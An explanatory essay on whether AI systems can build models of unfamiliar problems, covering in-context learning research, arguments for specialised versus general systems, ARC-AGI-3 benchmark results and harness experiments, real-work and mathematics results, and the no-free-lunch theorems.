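The simplest case has one weight. Suppose the weight is 3, and attention passes on the number 2 without the prompt and 4 with it. The results are 6 and 12. Someone who wanted 12 without using the prompt could leave the input at 2 and change the weight to 6. With lists of numbers in place of single ones, a change that works is

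$$\Delta W = \frac{W\,(a_{\text{prompt}} - a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^{2}}$$

- W is the table of weights, and ΔW is the change to it.
- a is what attention passes on without the prompt, and a with the subscript "prompt" is what it passes on with it.
- The symbol ⊤ turns a column of numbers into a row, and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in a.

The equivalence is exact, and it shows that a prompt can have the same effect as retraining, but it doesn't show that the temporary weights represent the card game. The same algebra works for any text that comes before the question, including gibberish. The change in the weights also depends on the question, so two questions about the same game would get different temporary weights.

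### Evidence of temporary models

Researchers can look for a representation of a problem in a system's activations, then remove it and see whether the answers get worse. They can also change the task, because a system with a model of the problem should be able to use it for a new goal.

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) used both methods. They placed 16 or 25 everyday words at random on a hidden grid or line. For the grids, the model read a long list in which each word was followed by one of its neighbours. Its representations of neighbouring words became more alike, until its activations reflected the layout of the grid, which had not appeared in its training.

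The models then had to use the map. Each was shown pairs of words that followed a rule, such as "move two places down", and had to apply the rule to another word. Open-weights models, whose parameters are public, were right only about 40 per cent of the time on the 4-by-4 grid. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some of them scored above 75 per cent, so understanding the rule wasn't their main difficulty. Lepori and colleagues found that the models' maps were largely "inert", meaning that they were present but played no part in the response.

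They also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Some did much better on lines, but all did badly on grids. These models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do now. But the experiment shows that forming a model and using it are separate achievements, and the model-building claim requires both.

In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) got more use out of the maps by showing each model worked examples from other grids, with the words in different places, before the real problem. This improved the results of nine models from seven families. It helped even when the example grids had a different shape from the one in the question, so the models can't just have copied the answers.

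The worked examples didn't make the maps more accurate. To test whether the models used the maps more after seeing the examples, Matsutani and colleagues erased the grid information from the activations and compared the effect with that of erasing unrelated information. Erasing the grid information lowered the models' chances of answering correctly by more, and the difference was larger after worked examples. This is direct evidence that a language model can build a temporary model of a new problem and rely on it. The models relied on the maps only partly, however, since some of the improvement came from shortcuts, such as ruling out words that couldn't be the answer. The maps were also of fixed layouts, which are simpler than a card game or a hospital ward, where things change.

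In-context learning therefore seems to include model-building in some cases and not in others, even within the same network. If researchers could remove every such representation and the system still handled unfamiliar problems well, the view that one broad system is enough would be a real alternative to the model-building claim. If the system could no longer handle those problems, the two views would describe the same process. Experiments on small grids can't decide this for large models in practical use. Agüera y Arcas himself told the Poggio Lab that the real question about a world model is how well it generalises, since a look-up table generalises very poorly and a simulation very well.

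### The case for specialised tools

Sceptics sometimes point out that humans are already general intelligences, and that there are about eight billion of them, many working for a few dollars an hour. Few people think a shortage of humans is the world's main problem, so it isn't obvious that artificial general intelligences would help much. The sceptics argue that progress comes mostly from better tools, and that each generation of tools takes time and materials to make. Bronze Age smiths may have been clever enough to make steel, but they had no furnaces hot enough. The sceptics want AI to supply more good tools, each suited to its job, because they think combining unrelated functions can make a tool useless for its main purpose.

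The usual reply is that artificial workers could be faster and cheaper than people, work better in teams and, above all, be easy to copy. A hospital has to train each doctor to read a new kind of scan, but once a program has learned to do it, copies can run in every hospital. This answers the point about the eight billion people but not the one about the hammer, because a narrow program is just as easy to copy as a general one.

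A better answer to the hammer argument is that a general system might be more like a workshop than a tool. A builder whose jobs keep changing might well want a workshop that can make both hammers and teaspoons, even if nobody wants a single tool that is both. The sceptics are right that even the best general system would have to wait for some things, such as trials to find out whether the cancer treatments it designs work.

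### Armstrong's three abilities

Stuart Armstrong gave a numerical example of how specialisation could win in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*. He imagined machines with three abilities, social, spatial and scientific, each scored from 0 to 100. A machine's power is the product of its three scores. He then supposed that these three machines take equal effort to build:

| Social | Spatial | Scientific | Sum of scores | Power |
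|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 45 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 110 | 2,500 |

Multiplying the scores normally favours balance. If every point took the same effort, a builder with enough effort for 30 points would do better with (10, 10, 10), worth 1,000, than with (20, 5, 5), worth 500. The social specialist wins in the table only because the same effort gives it 110 points. Armstrong suggested this could happen if high social intelligence were fairly easy to build but hard to combine with other abilities. He gave no evidence that this is true of real abilities.

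Even his specialist needs some of each other ability, because a zero in any one of them would reduce its power to zero. He concluded that the most effective and dangerous AI might have the bare minimum of general intelligence and an overwhelming advantage in one area.

Armstrong also assumed that specialists are hard to combine. In his example, combining (100, 5, 5) with (5, 100, 5) gives only (21, 21, 5), which has a power of 2,205, less than either machine alone. If each machine could contribute its best ability in full, the result would be (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000. Drexler's collection of AI services depends on combining specialists much more successfully than Armstrong assumed.

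Armstrong added the example after another LessWrong contributor, Wei Dai, objected, asking how he would explain human success. Wei Dai argued that people have specialised in hundreds or thousands of fields, such as chemical engineering and programming, before evolution could produce a species with a built-in talent for any of them. This suggests that making a general intelligence and letting it specialise is one of the best ways to get good work in a new field. Armstrong replied that humans score poorly on measures of intelligence that don't take humans as the standard, but that "a minimum of understanding and planning go a long way". He also credited much of human success to society, which lets each generation build on earlier work.

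Dai's argument is strong, but the contest between generalists and specialists was one-sided in evolution. Evolution would need a very long time to produce a natural chemical engineer, whereas people can write a specialised program in months. A general learner has its greatest advantage when new problems arise faster than anyone can build specialists for them. Human experts also don't fit neatly on either side, since a chemical engineer is a general learner who has acquired specialised models.

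### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, propose giving up AGI as a goal. The group, which includes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argues that even humans aren't general in any meaningful way. They would aim instead for superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They measure SAI by how fast it acquires new skills.

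Their first argument for specialisation is that resources are limited, so a system with a fixed amount of energy has less for each task as it takes on more. Training on several tasks at once can help if the tasks have something in common, but it can also cause "negative transfer", in which the tasks compete for the same parameters and performance suffers. They cite AlphaFold, which became so accurate at predicting protein shapes because it was designed and trained for that problem. They don't expect one AI that both predicts protein shapes and folds laundry to beat a specialist at either task.

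The argument about energy is strong against a system that must master all its tasks in advance, but much weaker against one that learns each task when it comes up, because such a system uses no energy on tasks it is never given.

Goldfeder and colleagues also make an exception for a system that specialises internally, for example by containing separate submodels or by sending each query to a different part of its network. This makes the hospital's choice between one product and three less clear, because the single product might contain three specialists. The model-building claim depends on whether that product could produce a fourth specialist when the hospital needed one.

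SAI requires exactly this. It is also as broad as many definitions of AGI, since it covers every task that humans can do. Each skill the system learns can be narrow, but it has to be able to learn an enormous variety of them. Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is most similar to Chollet's, though they object to calling such a system "general" and to using human intelligence as the benchmark. They also expect fast learners to benefit from a world model, which lets a system simulate the results of its actions before it tries them. SAI is close to the model-building claim, but it is limited to useful problems and emphasises speed.

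But speed alone is a weaker measure than Chollet's. The preloaded card-game system, which scores zero on Chollet's formula, would look like the fastest possible learner because it needs no time to adapt. A fair test of SAI would have to use tasks the developers couldn't have prepared for and give every system the same amount of practice and computing power. Examiners would also have to decide which tasks outside the human range are useful enough to include, because Goldfeder and colleagues don't define "utility".

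## How machines build models for unfamiliar tasks, and how well they do

Engineers have three main ways to make a machine produce a model for a new task. Automated machine learning searches for a statistical model that fits a table of data. A pre-trained predictor such as TabPFN fits a new table in one pass. A language model can write a program for the task, test it and revise it. The first two need a person to turn the problem into a table first, whereas a language model can start from a description or from its own experiments.

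### Automated machine learning

To predict missed appointments, the hospital would give the software a table with one row for each past appointment, and specify which column to predict, how to measure success and how long to search. The software fills gaps in the table, then trains and scores many candidate models, such as decision trees and neural networks with different settings. Better programs use the scores so far to choose which settings to try next, and often combine several good candidates. The result is a trained model that estimates how likely each new patient is to miss an appointment.

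A long search can make a model look better than it is. Suppose a thousand candidates are each right 80 per cent of the time, make their mistakes independently, and are tested on the same 200 appointments. By luck alone, the best will probably score about 89 per cent. Real candidates tend to make the same mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller, but engineers still keep some data out of the search for a final check.

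The table itself causes other failures. If one column records whether the hospital sent a "sorry we missed you" letter, the software will find a nearly perfect model that is useless, because nobody can fill in that column before the appointment. If the local bus company cancels a route next year, the model will keep predicting from the old pattern. The software can't detect either problem, because it has no information about what letters or buses are, and it can't collect different data.

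### Pre-trained predictors

Automated machine learning starts a new search for each table, whereas TabPFN does most of its learning beforehand. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) trained TabPFN, a transformer, on roughly a hundred million artificial tables. They generated each table from a random web of causes and effects, where one made-up quantity might depend on two others plus some noise. They then gave the transformer some rows with their answers and trained it to predict the missing answers in other rows.

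The hospital gives the trained network its past appointments and the new ones together, and the network predicts all the missing answers at once. This is in-context learning with a table instead of text. In effect, TabPFN averages over the kinds of process that could have produced the table, giving more weight to those that fit the known rows. Solomonoff induction does the same with all computable processes, but TabPFN covers a much narrower range, which depends on how its designers generated the artificial tables.

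On tables of up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest earlier methods tuned for four hours. In November 2025, Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN, released TabPFN-2.5 for tables of up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns. The new version matched the accuracy of AutoGluon, an automated machine-learning program that was given four hours to search.

TabPFN works less well on tables much larger than those it was designed for, or with patterns unlike any in its training data. It would also wrongly rely on the "sorry we missed you" column, because it too depends on a person to choose sensible data.

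### Language models that write programs

A language model can write a program that reproduces a set of examples. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two examples, in which "abc" becomes "cba" and "cab" becomes "bac". A program that reverses the string fits both, and so does one that swaps the first and last letters. Telling which is right requires a longer string, such as "abcd", which becomes "dcba" when reversed and "dbca" when only the first and last letters are swapped.

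Running the model in a loop can find and correct such mistakes. The model writes a program, a computer runs it on the known examples, and the model uses any errors to write a better version. ARC Prize (2025) described several systems that solved grid puzzles this way. One wrote its programs in ordinary language, while another wrote them in Python and built a library of reusable parts. A loop from the company Poetiq raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2, a set of such puzzles, from 31 to 54 per cent, but increased the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to about $31. The best models have since scored above 95 per cent.

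The same competition produced CompressARC, which trains a new network for every puzzle. It starts with random parameters, trains only on that puzzle, and looks for the most compact description of the examples. It solved 20 per cent of the easier ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, taking about 20 minutes for each. CompressARC is the most literal example of the model-building claim, but it was much weaker than systems that started with a large language model's knowledge.

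ARC Prize concluded in 2025 that AI could reliably automate a task if the underlying model knew enough about the subject and the task gave feedback that a computer could check. Puzzles with worked examples provide that feedback. In many real tasks, a system has to work out for itself the rules and what counts as success.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 to test this. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical report, each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player has up to seven controls, such as direction keys, a click and an undo button, but nobody explains what they do or how to win. The grid changes only when the player acts, so fast reactions don't help.

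The 135 games have at least six levels each. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided numbers, letters, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that two games weren't variations on one idea by asking whether a single program could solve both while being at most half as long as two separate solutions. ARC Prize has published 25 of the games as a demonstration and uses the other 110, which are harder and deliberately different, for official tests.

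Members of the public tried the games at a test centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the number of participants as 458, and the technical report gives it as 486. They received a fee for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they completed. They could attempt each game only once.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two people completed each one. A typical person may not be able to complete them all. People completed the public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All ten people who tried one game completed it, but only two of fourteen completed another.

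The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with the median person who completed the same level:

$$S_l = \min\left(\left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^{2},\ 1.15\right) \qquad E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l \, S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

- S is the score for one level, l is the level's number, h is the human median and a is the number of actions the AI took.
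- E is the score for the whole game, n is the number of levels and k is the number that the AI completed.
- Each level's weight is its number, so level 6 counts six times as much as level 1.
- The first term in E stops very efficient play on early levels from making up for unfinished later ones.

The final result is the average of E across all the games. Thinking, writing notes and running code don't count as actions, so an AI can use any amount of computing power on each move.

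Because the ratio is squared, extra actions lower the score sharply. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that an AI that takes twice as many actions as the human median gets only 25 per cent of the credit. In a six-level game, a player who matches the median on five levels but never finishes the sixth scores 71 per cent, while one who finishes all six in twice the median number of actions scores 25 per cent.

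### Scores below 1 per cent

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent on the private games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.2 per cent and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.1 per cent.

The forum contributor momom2 objected that the scoring exaggerated the contrast between people and AI, because it guaranteed high human scores and penalised anything below them. The objection is partly right, since the human figure of 100 per cent counts a game as solvable if two people in about ten completed it, while the AI figure is an average that also penalises inefficiency. But the scoring can't explain most of the gap. ARC Prize stopped a model once it had used five times the human median on a level, so every level a model completed earned at least 4 per cent.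 A model with a total score of 0.5 per cent therefore completed at most an eighth of the levels, by weight.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined why these two models scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent, no better than the models before them. AI coding tools compared 160 recordings of the models' play and reasoning with correct strategies for the public games, and people checked the findings.

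In the most common failure, called "True Local Effect, False World Model", the AI noticed what an action did but didn't work out how this fitted into the game. In one game, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a pattern. By its sixth action, Opus 4.7 had seen that one control turned the container and another poured or dipped the paint. It never put the two facts together, and scored zero.

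The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about matching keys as if it were *Breakout* and wasted actions testing rules that didn't apply. Sometimes a model completed a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. That level could be completed despite the mistake, but the next one required pushing shapes into place, and the model never recovered.

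Opus 4.7 failed by settling quickly on a theory and keeping to it when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more theories, including some correct ones, but didn't commit to any of them long enough to make a plan. In spring 2026, both could notice facts about a new problem but rarely turned them into a model they could use.

### GPT-6 Astra's results

By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could play almost every game in the same private set. Its score depended heavily on the harness. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the history when it gets too long. ARC Prize tested Astra in both, at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model reasons before it answers.

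| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The median excludes people who failed the level, so Astra was compared with the more successful players. ARC Prize found that once Astra understood the rules, it usually played about as efficiently as a person or better. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people, even in games it could solve.

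Despite this efficiency, the 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses.

Astra's notes were compact models of the games. It invented a shorthand in which "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" was a plan for moving coloured mechanisms in a particular order. Other notes recorded the player's position and direction, what it was carrying, and where to click to rotate something. This goes further than Opus 4.7 got with the paint container, where it worked out only that a control turned it.

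In a separate test, Astra could run its own code, and it wrote software for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then added one for the rules of combat, one for moving patrols, and one to compare its predictions with what happened. These are task-specific models, and Astra extended its model as it discovered more of the game, instead of starting again.

Other companies' models soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists these scores and others, alongside scores for the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which include worked examples.

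| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.09% |
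| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100.00% |

The list doesn't show which harness produced each score, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accepts either, so small differences mean little, but large ones are more informative. GPT-5.6 and Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, could find the rule in most puzzles when someone supplied the examples, but did badly when they had to gather the evidence themselves by acting.

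Keeping the test games private prevents a model from memorising them, but companies could still train models on thousands of similar games. The technical report suggests that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2. While solving a puzzle, Gemini 3 used the benchmark's code for colours, although nobody had told it the code or the name of the test. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra doesn't estimate how much Astra trained on similar games. If it trained on them a lot, it would score lower on Chollet's measure of intelligence, which counts relevant prior knowledge against a system, but it would still have had to work out the rules of each private game.

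### Writing the model as a program

The Schema harness makes model-building a fixed part of the method. In Zeng and colleagues' system, a language model goes through four steps, in whatever order it chooses:

1. It writes a program that represents the objects in the game and predicts what each action will do.
2. It runs the program on every action so far and looks for wrong predictions.
3. It searches inside the program for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal or tests an uncertain rule.
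4. It plays the sequence in the real game, and the harness stops it as soon as a prediction fails.

For example, the program might predict that a key will stay orange when the player carries it over a certain square. If the key turns blue, the harness cancels the rest of the plan, and the language model has to work out what the square does.

On the 25 public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7 per cent in Anthropic's ordinary coding harness, where it could already write notes and run code, and 99.2 per cent in Schema. In Schema it completed every game, using 57 per cent as many actions as the human baseline. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 62.3 to 96.7 per cent at maximum effort, and Claude Opus 4.8's rose from 45.4 to 86.1 per cent.

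Zeng and colleagues then removed parts of Schema and tested Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games.

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Without checks against past actions | 62.3% |
| Without the planning tools | 59.2% |
| With a written description instead of a program | 58.8% |
| Without stopping when a prediction fails | 52.4% |

The biggest loss came from ignoring failed predictions. In one game, the player refuels at stations that work only once. Without the automatic stop, the language model assumed that it could reuse them, continued for 42 actions after the first sign that it was wrong, and ran out of fuel at an empty station. Being able to search for a plan also helped. In a later level of the same game, the program had correctly predicted all 252 recorded moves, but the language model had to work out its route without a search and took 233 actions, compared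 with 65 when it could search. As in the word-grid experiments of Lepori and colleagues, having an accurate model did not guarantee using it well.

With GPT-6 Astra, Schema also solved all 21 public games in DiG-bench, where players discover hidden rules about strings of symbols. In MazeBench, a three-dimensional world of 256 rooms, it learned that a player on ice slides until something stops them. About 25,000 actions later, it used this rule to plan a 38-move route through a different room, and every prediction was correct.

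### Whether the model has to be a program

Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested whether the program was responsible for results like these. He gave OpenAI models the 25 public games under four versions of the instructions. One version required a written description of how the game worked, and another also required a program that simulated it. The most demanding version added regular simplification and required the program to reproduce every recorded screen exactly. The fourth required simplification without these checks, and its results usually fell between those of the others.

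| Model and effort | Description only | Program required | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 74.8% |

Requiring a program didn't reliably help, and it lowered both of GPT-5.5's scores. Adding simplification and checks gave the best result every time, but used about two to three times as many resources as the description alone. In a follow-up, GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort completed every level with the description alone and scored 96.0 per cent, compared with 98.8 per cent for the most demanding version.

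This seems to conflict with the result for Schema, which lost 14 points when it used a description instead of a program. But Schema's other tools work by running the program, so replacing it probably weakened them too. Rodionov's models could also still write short pieces of code at any time. Both experiments suggest that a program is most useful when it is checked against the evidence.

In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) got similar gains from a much simpler harness, which records every action and screen in a log and lets the language model search the log with code. This raised scores on the public games by an average of 18 percentage points. The resulting scores were within a few points of those from the best specialised harnesses, or above them, and took between a sixth and a quarter as many tokens, the pieces of text that models process. The models sometimes wrote a simulator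 of the game anyway and tested it against the log. Astra wrote its maze software in this harness.

These experiments show that strong systems can do without a permanent program, but none of them removes model-building altogether. Even Rodionov's simplest version keeps a description of the rules.

### Where the generality lies

Astra scored 62.7 per cent in ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter, mainly because the Provider Adapter let it keep more from one move to the next. In the Standard harness, it kept only a short set of notes. Its trained parameters were the same in both, so training can't explain the difference. More reasoning doesn't explain most of it either, since Astra scored 34 points more with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness.

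The Provider Adapter contains no information about the games. It returns Astra's earlier reasoning to it, so the trained model discovers the rules itself and the harness lets it build on those discoveries. ARC Prize thinks that a future AGI should succeed even in the Standard harness. That is reasonable, but the people in the test centre kept their memories between moves, so the Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions they were tested under.

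Schema contributes more, because people designed its cycle of theories, tests and plans. The technical report warns that a score achieved with a harness like this can reflect its designers' intelligence instead of the AI's. Researchers at Duke University developed one harness using three of the games. In an early trial, it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one other game, but left it at 0 on another. Schema's success on DiG-bench and MazeBench weakens that criticism, though all three benchmarks have hidden rules that a player can discover by trying things.

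The trained model still affects the score more than the method does. Moving from GPT-5.4 at high effort to GPT-5.5 at extra high effort raised the average score of Rodionov's four versions from 34 to 73 per cent. With the model and effort fixed, the best and worst versions differed by only 5 to 14 points. A harness can help a model use its ability to learn new rules, but these results give little reason to think that a harness can make up for the lack of that ability. The most accurate claim is that GPT-6 Astra, in a harness that preserves its reasoning, can build adequate models of this kind of game.

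### Open-ended work

The games' fixed rules and clear goals make it possible to build an exact simulator. This is seldom possible for paid work, where the same AI systems perform worse.

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent managed 2.5 per cent in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Astra still fell short of the professional on almost four projects in five, although its results on ARC-AGI-3 were nearly perfect.

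The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that these tasks require a model to gather background information, use tools and cope with complications that Epoch's staff face. Staff marked the results by the standards they apply to each other's work. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65 per cent of the available marks.

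*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although it scored higher on ARC-AGI-3. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre.

Most of the weaknesses Hong describes are in checking and revising. The models relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the most important findings, and preferred their own work to better work by people. A wrong prediction in a game forces the system to change its theory, but a report that leaves out its main finding produces no such signal, so the system has to notice the omission itself. Epoch's tasks come from one organisation and don't represent all work, but they show that a system that succeeds at discovering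 fixed rules can still judge poorly when the goal is vague.

### One system for theorems across mathematics

Mathematics has a precise standard of success but an enormous variety of problems. In 2013, a LessWrong commenter imagined a program that could prove thousands of theorems, and the results of 2026 come close to that.

In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. According to The Washington Post, the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck said that the model was a general one, with no special training for mathematics, and that it worked without human input. That summer, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, Claude Fable found a counterexample in higher dimensions to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra, and an early version of Astra solved ten major open problems.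 The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 of computing at its usual prices.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results from most areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. The model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27 per cent. For 42 per cent, there was a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14.

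Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that nearly all of OpenAI's hundreds of new math results came from a single agent with a single prompt. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says that the model used one of his favourite techniques, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another, in two extremely different problems.

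On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, by working with the company's internal Claude models. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The list includes work by people with heavy help from AI. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples make up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so most of the AI results aren't just lucky searches for an exception.

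This largely answers the complaint that AI programs handle one problem at a time. It also weakens the objection that people supply the generality by deciding how to apply a method to each problem. For most of OpenAI's results, the model had to find the method as well as carry it out. But people chose the problems, and the model solved or partly solved only about 9 per cent of those it received. A computer can also check a complete formal proof without judging whether the theorem was worth proving, whereas Epoch's tasks have no comparable check.

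## Whether any method can work for every problem

The results of 2026 show that a single system can build models for a growing range of problems. The strongest version of the model-building claim requires a system that can do this for every possible problem, which is mathematically impossible. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. This is called the halting problem, and if "any problem" includes it, then no computer qualifies as general.

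A more modest version covers only problems that some computer program could solve. One tool might find or write the right program for each problem. Mathematical limits apply to this version too, but they leave more room for a useful general tool.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems show that all learning methods perform equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. Wolpert, who began publishing the theorems in the 1990s, describes them in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) as a formal version of David Hume's doubts about predicting the future from the past.

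Suppose a hospital wants to predict whether patients will miss their appointments from two facts: whether they travel by bus and whether it is raining. There are four combinations, and a rule gives an outcome for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. The hospital has records for three of the combinations, and all of those patients attended. Two rules fit the records:

| Travels by bus | Raining | Rule A | Rule B |
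|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Attends | Attends |
| No | Yes | Attends | Attends |
| Yes | No | Attends | Attends |
| Yes | Yes (no records) | Attends | Misses |

If all 16 rules were equally likely at the start, A and B are equally likely now. The fourth combination gives "attends" under A and "misses" under B, so any learner, however sophisticated, has a 50 per cent chance of being right whichever it predicts. The same is true whatever the three records contain, because two rules always remain and they differ only on the fourth combination.

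The hospital's managers wouldn't treat the two rules as equally likely. They know that rain delays buses, so they would take Rule B seriously even though every patient on record attended. That knowledge has to come from outside the three records.

The result depends on these assumptions:

- Only unseen cases count. A learner that remembered the three known outcomes and guessed the fourth would average 87.5 per cent over all four.
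- Each prediction is simply right or wrong. With other ways of scoring errors, the theorem may not hold.
- Every possible rule is equally likely.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give an example in which all prediction methods have the same distribution of mistakes across possible histories, as well as the same average. Someone predicts each morning, for three days, whether breakfast will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three histories and three mistakes in one history.

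In 1997, Wolpert and William Macready published a similar theorem about search. An engineer looking for the machine setting that wastes the least energy would normally test a few settings and move in the direction that reduces waste. This works no better than moving in the direction that increases waste when the results are averaged over every possible way of assigning amounts of waste to settings.

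These theorems also apply to a tool that builds a new model for each problem. *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) suggests that an AI able to choose from many algorithms would not be subject to them, but a procedure that examines the data, chooses an algorithm and runs it is itself an algorithm that turns data into predictions. Wolpert illustrates this with cross-validation, in which engineers hold back some data and choose the model that predicts it best. Over all possible problems, choosing the model that predicts the held-back data worst would do just as well.

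### Why the problems people meet are different

Making every rule equally likely is the same as tossing a fair coin to decide the outcome for each combination of facts. Nobody can learn to predict fair coin tosses, so Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this assumption amounts to assuming that learning is impossible.

Almost none of the possible rules for predicting missed appointments have a pattern that would allow a short description. With 20 yes-or-no facts about each patient, there are about a million combinations of facts and 2 to the power of about a million possible rules. Fewer than one in 2^1,000,000 of these rules can be described in under 1,000 bits. A hospital's real problems almost always involve rules from this tiny minority, because many patients miss appointments for the same reasons.

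The search theorem has an equally unrealistic condition. As Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, all search methods perform equally on a finite set of equally likely problems only if the set is "closed under permutation". This means that for each problem in the set, the set must also contain every version that shuffles which setting gives which result. A set containing a map of the Alps would also have to contain every map that rearranges the same heights. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the kinds of problem that matter in practice are unlikely to meet this condition.

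However, showing that real problems are unevenly distributed doesn't show which method suits them. Wolpert proves that a method's performance depends on how well it matches the distribution of problems, and that a method which does better than another on some distributions must do correspondingly worse on the rest. A hospital that relies on cross-validation assumes that its problems are of the kind where cross-validation works. That assumption is very probably right, but according to Wolpert nobody has stated it precisely.

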